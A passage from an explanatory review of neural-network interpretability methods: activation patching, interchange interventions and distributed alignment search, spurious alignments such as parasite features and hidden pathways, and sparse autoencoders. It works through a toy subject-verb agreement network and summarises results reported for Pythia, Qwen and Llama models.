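The failures concern one kind of edit. The probe may have found something like h2, while the models used the answer along another direction, and Xun acknowledges that learned interventions might succeed where these failed. The measurements were also coarser in the larger models. The largest effect in any model was 0.016, below the noise floor for the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033). Xun also tried stronger edits, but they had no more effect, so weak edits are probably not the whole explanation. A partial repeat on two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave similar results, but under rules set in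 advance Xun could rate it only as weak evidence.

### Patching from another input

In activation patching, the experimenter records an activation while the network runs on a source input, then substitutes it for the corresponding activation while the network runs on a base input. Barez and colleagues contrast this with amnesic probing, which erases information to test whether behaviour suffers without it, whereas patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

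If the base is "the key" and the source is "the keys", patching the whole state turns (−1, −1, 0) into (+1, +1, 0), and the network outputs "are". The state therefore carries the difference between the inputs that determines the verb, but that difference could be number or the final "s". Experimenters try to avoid this ambiguity by choosing inputs that differ only in the property of interest, but Harding points out that such pairs are easy to build only for simple linguistic settings.

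She also objects that patching assumes what the experiment is meant to find out, because using a source as an example of the singular requires assuming that the network represents it as singular. That assumption would be false for "news" in the version of the toy network that treats a final "s" as plural. If the experimenter patched from "news", the verb would become "are", and the experimenter might conclude that the state has nothing to do with number. Testing for misrepresentation requires knowing what the network would have done had it represented this input correctly, but patching shows only what it does with the state it formed for another input.

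Patching can also replace a single component. Swapping h1 from "the keys" into "the key" gives (+1, −1, 0), and the network outputs "are". Swapping h2 instead gives (−1, +1, 0), and the output stays "is". These swaps distinguish h1 from h2, which a probe cannot do.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

An interchange intervention is the same swap, made to test a hypothesis about how the network works, stated as a simple algorithm. For the toy network, the algorithm might find the noun's number, store it in a variable N and use N to choose the verb. The experimenter decides which part of the network should correspond to N, swaps that part's activations between two inputs, makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs.

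The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if such comparisons always come out the same. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention τ(i)

for every input and every intervention on the matched parts. The function τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, for example by reading h1 = +1 as "N is plural". One should get the same result by changing the network and then translating as by translating first and then changing the algorithm.

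Real networks rarely satisfy this perfectly, so researchers measure interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs agree. Pairing each of the toy network's six nouns with every noun, itself included, gives 36 swaps. If h1 stands for N, the outputs agree in all 36. If h2 stands for N, the swap never changes the verb, so the outputs agree only in the 18 cases where the nouns are both singular or both plural. A completely irrelevant component would therefore have an IIA of 50% here.

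A low score may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong coordinates. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a small network that computes "and" for two inputs, each 0 or 1. It first rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, which spreads each input over both hidden neurons. It then adds the two hidden values and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 on (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on (1, 1). Suppose we take the first hidden value to represent the first input, and copy it from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). If it did represent the first input, both inputs would now count as 1 and the network would output "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation before the swap and restore it afterwards, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

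### Learning the rotation

Nobody knows the right rotation in a real network, so Geiger and colleagues learn it. Their method, distributed alignment search or DAS, starts with a trained network and a hypothesised algorithm and leaves both unchanged. It rotates the activations for a base and a source, replaces some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, rotates back and lets the network finish. The algorithm supplies the output that the swap ought to produce. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to it, over many pairs. In the notation of Muratore and Mathis, the edited activation is

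h′ = πh(source) + (I − π)h(base)

where π keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the chosen subspace, and I − π keeps the rest.

They tried DAS on a hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. A small three-layer network solved the task perfectly, even for objects it had not seen in training. They wanted to know whether the network works out if each pair matches and then compares the two results, as people are thought to do.

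| What the hypothesised algorithm stores | IIA with DAS | IIA with groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

These are the best scores at the first layer, where chance is about 0.50. The right-hand column comes from a search through groups of neighbouring neurons. The groups closest to the learned rotation scored somewhat higher for the main hypothesis, at 0.73, but still far below DAS. In later layers the score for the main hypothesis never exceeded 0.67. The near-perfect score for the first pair alone isn't evidence against the main hypothesis, since an algorithm that stores both relations also stores the first pair's relation.

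The DAS results are the best of three runs, scored on the same pairs used to fit the rotation, so the search itself may account for some of the success. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. IIA didn't rise in the small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. DAS can find a rotation that imitates the algorithm if a network has enough random structure, and such spurious successes are a serious problem for the method.

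Even a genuine success may not settle what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also tested a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when a single word changes, as when "taxi" becomes "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But by learning a second rotation inside this subspace, they could swap the identity of one of the words separately, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace held the identities of the two words, and the model had not yet computed the relation between them. In the equality network, the same test for the first object's identity scored only 0.51, so the subspace there seems to hold the relation itself.

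The first result couldn't have revealed this difference because, as Muratore and Mathis observe, IIA depends only on the algorithm's outputs, not on how it gets from its variables to its answer. An algorithm that stores "entails" and one that stores both words give the same outputs when the experimenter swaps everything they store. Muratore and Mathis therefore do without the algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the experimenter only has to list the option labels and specify that a patch from a question whose fourth option is correct should make the model choose the fourth label. Their method located variables about as well as the supervised method when both had the same amount of data and training.

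### Inheriting content from a causal variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that if an algorithm passes these tests, the network's state means what the algorithm's variable means, at least in some cases. They call the idea functionalist because a state gets its content from its role in the system. In the equality algorithm, one variable depends on whether the last two inputs match and helps to decide the answer. If those inputs represent faces with particular expressions, the variable represents whether the expressions are the same. A network state that realises this variable has the corresponding causal relations, so on this view it has the same content.

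On this proposal, h1 in the toy network inherits the content of N and h2 inherits no content, although both carry the same information. But the proposal assumes that the inputs and outputs already mean something. The pattern of causes alone doesn't make an input about faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard set that problem aside, and they don't commit to the stronger view that a state's content consists entirely of its role.

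Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a state of this kind can meet Harding's criteria for information and use. Misrepresentation is harder to establish. If a network sometimes treats two different faces as the same, we would like to say that its state misrepresents them. But a more complicated algorithm that makes exactly the same mistakes would match the network better. For example, the rule "plural if the noun ends in s" perfectly fits the toy network that answers "the news are", unlike the rule "plural if the noun is plural". If we always preferred the closest match, we would never find an error. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a simpler algorithm may still explain more, or that a larger system may treat the output as a mistake and correct it.

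What a state inherits also depends on how freely we may re-describe the network. For example, a circuit might compute whether the first pair of inputs matches and separately compute the final answer from all four inputs. No component stores whether the second pair matches, although one can deduce it from the other two values. To change that deduced variable, an experimenter may have to replace a whole function in the circuit, whereas setting one value would be enough in the original algorithm.

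In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) give a smaller example with two binary variables, x1 and x2. These are re-described as y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ, and y2, which equals x2. Setting x1 to 0 then means copying y2 into y1. They prove that a re-description is guaranteed to keep each concept in its own group of coordinates for every algorithm only if it doesn't mix the groups.

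Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even such a circuit implements the original algorithm in a minimal sense, because an experimenter could still control it as the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every true claim of this sort explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the system does with new inputs. If a child who can compare pairs of faces also knows up from down, the equality algorithm predicts that she can do the same task with arrows. If she can't, her internal state represented at most sameness of expression, not sameness in general.

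## How a successful intervention can mislead

If a swap in a network has the same effect as the corresponding swap in an algorithm, but for the wrong reason, anyone who follows Geiger, Harding and Icard will credit the network's state with a meaning it doesn't have. The alignment map may be flexible enough to carry out the algorithm itself, or it may combine two directions that are unrelated in the network's own processing. The swap may also create a state that no input produces, and so activate a mechanism the network never normally uses.

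### Maps that do the work themselves

DAS only rotates activations, so it can't isolate a variable that a network encodes along a curve. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test becomes uninformative if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map makes every swap produce the output the algorithm predicts.

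An absurd algorithm for the toy network shows how this is possible. The algorithm checks whether the noun has an odd number of letters and stores the answer in a variable L. It then compares L with the noun, and outputs the correct verb if L is right and the wrong verb if it isn't. L is always right on ordinary inputs, so the algorithm agrees with the network on all six nouns. But if we copy L from "king" (four letters) into the run on "queen" (five), L is wrong and the algorithm outputs "are".

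We can build a map that makes the network pass every such test. Six nouns and two values of L make twelve combinations. The map pairs the six that occur naturally with the states their nouns produce. It pairs the other six with states that no noun produces, chosen to give the wrong verb. For example, it pairs "queen" and an even L with (+1, 7, 7). To make the swap, we translate the state for "queen" into a noun and a value of L, change L, and translate back. The network receives (+1, 7, 7) and outputs "are", as the algorithm predicts. All 36 swaps agree with the algorithm, although the network never counts letters, because the map is a look-up table that contains the whole algorithm.

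The general proof does something similar layer by layer, and it needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the map can work out which input an activation came from.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output, so the map has somewhere to send the combinations that never occur.
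- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place and leave at least one neuron over in each layer.
- The network already solves the task. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer, which has to match the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random starting weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved the same for trained ones. The third assumption may fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

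The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, and such a map may be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained invertible neural networks to serve as maps. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, in which a prompt introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm stores whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, including untrained copies with random weights. The untrained copies reached an IIA of 100% at every size.

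The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task. The map most likely learned the task itself and read the input from the network's activations, much as a large probe can. The largest model began to solve the task only at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including before training. Simpler maps succeeded only after the model had trained for longer, and linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only at the end of training.

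Flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations found the expected variables easily only in the early layers. With the flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network. But IIA stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, perhaps because the map was still too small.

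Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Experimenters who allow only linear maps will miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Researchers using probes faced the same problem and did not solve it.

One control is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, since a map that succeeds there is probably performing the computation itself. Another is to test the map on values that were not in its training data. When the training and test sets for the indirect-object task used different names, the flexible map's IIA was low. The look-up table for the toy network would fail in the same way, because it has no entry for a new noun.

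Neither control sets a limit on how flexible a map may be. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case, because the IIA of linear maps rose with the model's accuracy during training, but they admit that they can't turn this into a formal argument. Even the linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

### Parasite features

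Even when the map is linear, a match can be spurious. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe linear maps that combine two unrelated directions, one that separates inputs by some property and one that steers the output. They call the combination a parasite feature.

Suppose someone claims that the toy network uses "are" for feminine nouns and "is" for masculine ones. This is false, because the verb depends only on h1. But suppose DAS picks the direction v = (1, 0, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between h1 and h3, and we swap along it from "queen" into "king". The two states extend along v by

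v · queen = (−1 + 2)/√2 = 1/√2

v · king = (−1 − 2)/√2 = −3/√2

The difference is 4/√2, so the swap adds that multiple of v to the state for "king":

(−1, −1, −2) + (4/√2)(1, 0, 1)/√2 = (+1, −1, 0)

This changes h1 from −1 to +1, and the network outputs "are", as the false claim predicts. The difference between the two nouns comes from h3, which never affects the verb. The swap changes the verb by carrying that difference into h1, which is the same for both nouns and is not otherwise connected to h3.

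The reverse swap, from "king" into "queen", gives (−3, −1, 0) and the verb "is", which also fits the claim. Swapping from "queen" into "queen" changes nothing, so the network still outputs "is". The claim requires "are", so it is false. Testing every pair, including each word with itself, would therefore rule it out.

Looking only at the state after the swap wouldn't reveal the problem. Copying h1 from "the keys" into "the key", which is a good test of number, also produces (+1, −1, 0). Both swaps leave the network in the same state, so everything downstream is the same too. One of them is parasitic because of where its new value of h1 came from.

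A linear map that isn't a rotation makes parasites easier to find. Any swap of a single coordinate under a linear map has the form

h′ = h(base) + [r · (h(source) − h(base))] w

where r is the direction along which the map reads the difference between the inputs, and w is the direction along which it writes the change. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. Other linear maps let them differ, so a small difference along r can cause a large change in the output. If the toy network recorded gender as ±0.1 instead of ±2, no rotation could use the swap from "queen" into "king" to raise h1 by more than 0.1. A map with r = (0, 0, 1) and w = (10, 0, 1) would raise it by 2.

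Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction cleanly separates two classes of input, another steers the output, and each class is compact enough that swaps within it don't change the answer. The two directions can be at right angles. Rotations can also find parasites, but under stricter conditions. Roughly, the gap between the classes must be large compared with how far the states vary along the steering direction. The toy network meets this condition because gender moves h3 by 2 either side of zero, while number moves h1 by only 1.

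The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answer when no swap is made. This assumption fails for the claim about feminine nouns, which is why swapping "queen" into "queen" shows that the claim is false. If a network gives the algorithm's answers without a swap, even a full set of pairs may not expose a false claim.

To look for parasites in real models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation, then applies a general linear map to two of the new coordinates. They trained such maps on Pythia-1B to make the gender of a singular subject control the number of the verb, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". The swaps had a strong effect in many layers. Rotations alone had some effect, though less consistently. The training set included pairs whose subjects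 had the same gender, but the target for these pairs was "no change" instead of the verb the claim predicts, so these pairs couldn't expose the parasite.

In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map made the intended verb about 17 times more likely relative to the other, compared with about 8 times for a rotation. But in GPT-2 Medium, rotations did slightly better than the more flexible maps. It isn't clear whether the rotations had found parasites too.

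A claim about addition is more worrying than the claim that English verbs agree with gender, because it's plausible. A natural algorithm for adding 27 and 64 adds the ones digits and, because they total more than 9, carries one into the tens. If we replace this "carry" value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of such problems, but earlier work had found no rotation that isolates the carry variable. The slightly more flexible map did seem to isolate it, most successfully at layer 20.

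Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think that this is a parasite. When they plotted the two dimensions that the map had found, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. All the real inputs sat in a region where the output was constant. In the same plot for genuine subject-verb agreement, the singular and plural inputs each lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

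They also trained the same kind of map to make the carry value add or subtract numbers other than 10. Its accuracy was at least 96.6% for every number from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 3 when there is a carry, so the map's success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries in this way.

Lastly, they deleted the two dimensions. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average (±0.13). The targeted deletion did slightly more damage than a typical random one, but 45% of all pairs of two-digit numbers need a carry, so a model that could no longer carry would presumably do much worse. Later components can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use these two dimensions to carry. It also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, because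 the model could encode one non-linearly.

Any alignment that needs more than a rotation is worth checking in three ways. Experimenters can include swaps between inputs with the same value and score them against the algorithm's real answer. They can delete the subspace to see whether the network needs it. They can also try to make the same property control outputs it shouldn't affect. If that works just as well, the original success is only weak evidence for the alignment.

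There is still no general test for a parasite. The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the network, which Sutter and colleagues explain only informally. We know from grammar that gender and verb number are unrelated, but carrying is supposed to affect the tens digit, so we can't use arithmetic to determine whether these two directions are unrelated inside Llama.

### States that no input produces

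Interventions on real networks often create states that no input produces, like (+1, −1, 0) in the toy network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes, some swap of coordinates will leave the natural range. They tested three common methods, including DAS, and found such departures in all three.

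Some departures are harmless, such as changing h2 alone in the toy network. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, so the output changes through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues had described a case of this kind in DAS, which they called an interpretability illusion. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, the illusion joins a direction that separates inputs but has no effect on the output to a dormant direction that would affect the output but doesn't vary between inputs. To reproduce it in the toy network, we can add a fourth number, h4, that is 0 for every noun, and let the downstream part compute

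"are" minus "is" = 2h1 + 4h4

The network behaves exactly as before. Swapping along (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2 from "queens" into "king" changes the state from (−1, −1, −2, 0) to (−1, 0, −2, 1), so the score becomes −2 + 4 = 2 and the network outputs "are". Swapping from a singular noun into a plural one changes "are" to "is", and swapping between nouns of the same number changes nothing. All 36 swaps therefore agree with the hypothesis that this direction stores grammatical number. But the swap never changes h1, the only component that normally decides the verb, so the experimenter is right that the network uses grammatical number but wrong about where.

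Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction the downstream part ignores isn't a fault in itself. As Sutter and colleagues describe the reply, the direction along which earlier layers faithfully write a property may overlap with directions that later layers ignore. In the original toy network, for example, (1, 1, 0)/√2 fairly describes where the upstream part stores number, even though it includes the unused h2. Swapping along this direction from "queens" into "king" gives (+1, +1, −2), which is the state for "kings". I think Wu and colleagues are right that a swap can involve ignored directions, but their reply doesn't justify the swap through h4, which relies on activity that no noun causes.

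A successful patch can work through the normal mechanism on one input and through a hidden pathway on another. Grant and colleagues built a small network whose score is the sum of three units and is positive only for inputs of class A. On natural inputs, the third unit is always inactive. They took the average difference between the two classes and added it to two inputs of class B. The network then classified both as class A. For one input, the first unit was active at 0.25, as it is for a natural input of class A. For the other, the first two units were inactive and the whole score of 0.5 came from the third.

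A patch can also cause problems that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the same network, the network classifies the patched input as A until a separate context value passes 0.75, then as a third class, C. Natural inputs switch to C only when the context value reaches 1. An experimenter who tested only low context values would miss the change. Testing the intervention in several contexts helps, but it is impossible to test every context.

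Grant and colleagues also tried to make DAS produce more natural states by penalizing the distance between each patched activation and the average of natural activations with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched states more natural without lowering IIA. In a synthetic network, DAS trained with a version of this penalty alone also transferred better to new classes. But a state can be close to natural ones and still activate a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell which departures from natural states are harmful.

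### Planting pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, so it's hard to judge a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

activity = max(0, u · x − b)

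where x is the input to an MLP layer, u is some direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts and the model's answers don't change, but an intervention can push x far enough to activate it. To find out whether a successful intervention depended on the planted units, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the answer flipped back.

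They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, mostly on subject–verb agreement and on choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Some pathways used new units or drove existing neurons outside their usual range. Others, which they call in-range pathways, acted through 128 existing neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

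Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones does not reliably reveal whether a success is genuine. Two standard distance measures never exceeded an AUROC of 0.62 on either task, and on the pronoun task they did worse than chance in every model, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46. Successes there that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

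Their own test looks downstream. They record the range of each later neuron over natural runs that give the same answer, then repeat the intervention with every neuron held within its range. The test score is

(margin before − margin after) / typical natural margin

where the margin is the model's preference for the answer it gave, and negative results count as 0. If the decision depended on unusual activity downstream, much of the margin disappears. A variant first moves the downstream activations towards nearby natural ones, which might catch unusual combinations.

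| Model and task | Planted pathway | Distance | Range test | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 64 neurons, range not limited | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2, pronouns | In-range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 64 neurons, range not limited | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | In-range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 64 neurons, range not limited | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
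| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | In-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 64 neurons, range not limited | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | In-range | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The figures are AUROCs for picking out wrong-mechanism successes among all successful interventions, and the distance is to the nearest natural activation. The range test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 wherever individual neurons left their range. These high scores are partly by design, especially for pathways made of new units, because holding those units at their natural value of 0 switches the pathways off. In-range pathways are the harder test. The variant detected many of them in the Pythia models, but no method was reliable for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

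A downstream test would also miss the gender parasite in the toy network. After that swap, h1 is +1 and the downstream part behaves exactly as it does for "tables". Experimenters need to check both where a value came from and what it does.

DAS was very good at finding the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, most of the margin came from those pathways in 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task. For agreement, the figure was at most about 7% in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS is rewarded only for changing the answer, so its training does not favour the model's normal mechanism over a planted pathway.

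Penalising unnatural downstream activity during training largely fixed this in GPT-2, the only model on which Liu and Chen have tried it. On the pronoun task, the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on these pathways fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked much less well when they barred DAS from both the main directions along which natural activations vary and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its successes on the pronoun task still relied mainly on planted pathways.

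Planted pathways can't show how often interventions mislead, so Liu and Chen also applied the range test to unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if it lost more than one typical margin. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model. Even when they barred DAS from the most important direction of variation in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The genuine signal there probably extends beyond the excluded direction.

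In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement were suspicious when DAS was barred from the top one or four directions (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), but only 2 of 55 were suspicious when 32 directions were excluded. In every suspicious case, the intervention had pushed neurons that are active on natural inputs out of their range. Liu and Chen treat these cases as candidates for further inspection. They can't confirm that the mechanism was abnormal without a planted pathway to switch off, and holding neurons in range can itself change how later layers behave.

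The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of their range. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. Unmodified models could therefore contain many in-range pathways that this test would miss.

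## Features found without labels

Probes and interchange interventions test concepts that researchers chose in advance, such as number, truth or carrying. Researchers can also derive candidates from the activations, which lets them find concepts nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features without using labels, and someone then has to work out what each feature represents. Newer methods train a language model to describe an activation directly in sentences.

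### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activations have entries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation as

h = a1f1 + a2f2 + … + amfm

where each f is a direction, m is much larger than the number of entries in h, and nearly all the coefficients are 0 for any one input. For example, three directions can share a plane if they are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, the activation's dot product with that direction is positive and its dot products with the other two are negative, so a rule that ignores negative values will pick out the right one. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and there is nothing left to read. Superposition therefore works only if most features are off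 most of the time. Because the directions overlap, changing one feature may also change others, as Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*.

An SAE tries to recover the directions and coefficients. Its encoder turns the activation into a longer list of feature values, z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

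ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the feature fires when its value in z is above 0. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z1 + z2 + … + zm)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards keeping the feature values low and mostly at 0, and λ sets the balance between them. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest values of z.

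Four features are enough for the toy network: plural (1, 1, 0)/√2, singular (−1, −1, 0)/√2, feminine (0, 0, 1) and masculine (0, 0, −1). The state for "queens" is √2 times plural plus 2 times feminine, with the other two features off. The reconstruction is perfect, but the plural feature points halfway between h1 and h2, and the network uses only h1. Training rewards an SAE for reproducing activations, whether or not the network uses what they contain.

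To label a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the network and find the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A person or a language model then describes what those passages have in common. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such passages per feature and got labels such as "sentiment terms".

### What a label should predict

If a feature's label is "plural nouns", we expect it to fire on plural nouns and not on other words. Most automated tests check only this. In the test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a second copy of GPT-4o-mini is given the label and 100 passages, half of which make the feature fire, and predicts which ones do. The score is its accuracy. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly used a variant called fuzzing, in which some passages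 have marks around the tokens that made the feature fire and others have marks around the wrong tokens. A language model uses the label to judge which marks are right. In simulation, an older method that needs more compute, a language model predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the predictions are correlated with the real values.

A label written from the strongest cases may not fit the weaker ones. The accuracy test combines 50 positive passages of varying strength into one score, so a label that fits only the stronger half, and correctly excludes all 50 negative passages, would still score 75%. The negative passages are random, so they rarely include a word like "children", which would reveal the mistake if a feature for a final "s" had been labelled "plural nouns". Reporting accuracy separately for each level of activation, and adding words like this to the negative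 passages, would make the test harder to pass.

The label should also predict what changing the feature does. In the toy network, "feminine" predicts perfectly when its feature fires, but changing that feature never affects the verb. RAVEL, a common test of editing, takes a sentence about Paris and replaces some of its feature values with those for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. However, the experimenters train a mask to choose which features to swap, without using the labels, so RAVEL only tests whether some set of features allows a clean edit. Testing a label would require choosing features by their labels and then checking whether the expected edit follows.

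### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether good labels depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In one kind of copy, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. As a control, they ran a trained model with its word vectors replaced by random ones, drawn anew each time a word occurred.

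The control scored close to chance on fuzzing, as it should. In the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also distinguished trained models from random ones by their label scores.

The good labels may come from the text itself. Any particular word or topic is absent from most passages, and a random network may pass this sparse structure on. A feature labelled "the word 'lion'" can therefore be genuine even in a network that has learned nothing. The one difference was that features in the trained networks' later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random copies mostly fired on only one or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that the usual scores do not measure how abstract a feature is.

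Korznikov and colleagues ran the complementary test, in which the language model is trained but parts of the SAE are random. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. In a second, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value had to stay at least 0.8. In a third, they froze the encoder's weights at random values, so the SAE could learn only the decoder and how strongly each feature had to respond before it fired.

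The restricted SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifying text from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned component. SAEs with fully random directions did noticeably worse on some measures. One explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary version, and SAEs with fixed decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. The tests can therefore detect a completely random decoder, but they barely distinguish a slightly adjusted one from an ordinary decoder.

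Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial 100-entry activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE's reconstruction score therefore doesn't show whether it has found the true directions. The method can work, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, but the other three designs recovered almost none in that case.

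### Features that come and go

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, which is a reason to doubt that SAEs find the features a network really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same counterpart in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared in a small Pythia model, and 30% in a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained SAEs on the Pythia model with nine different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

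Some unshared features had excellent labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, although its nearest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. So a good label does not indicate that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

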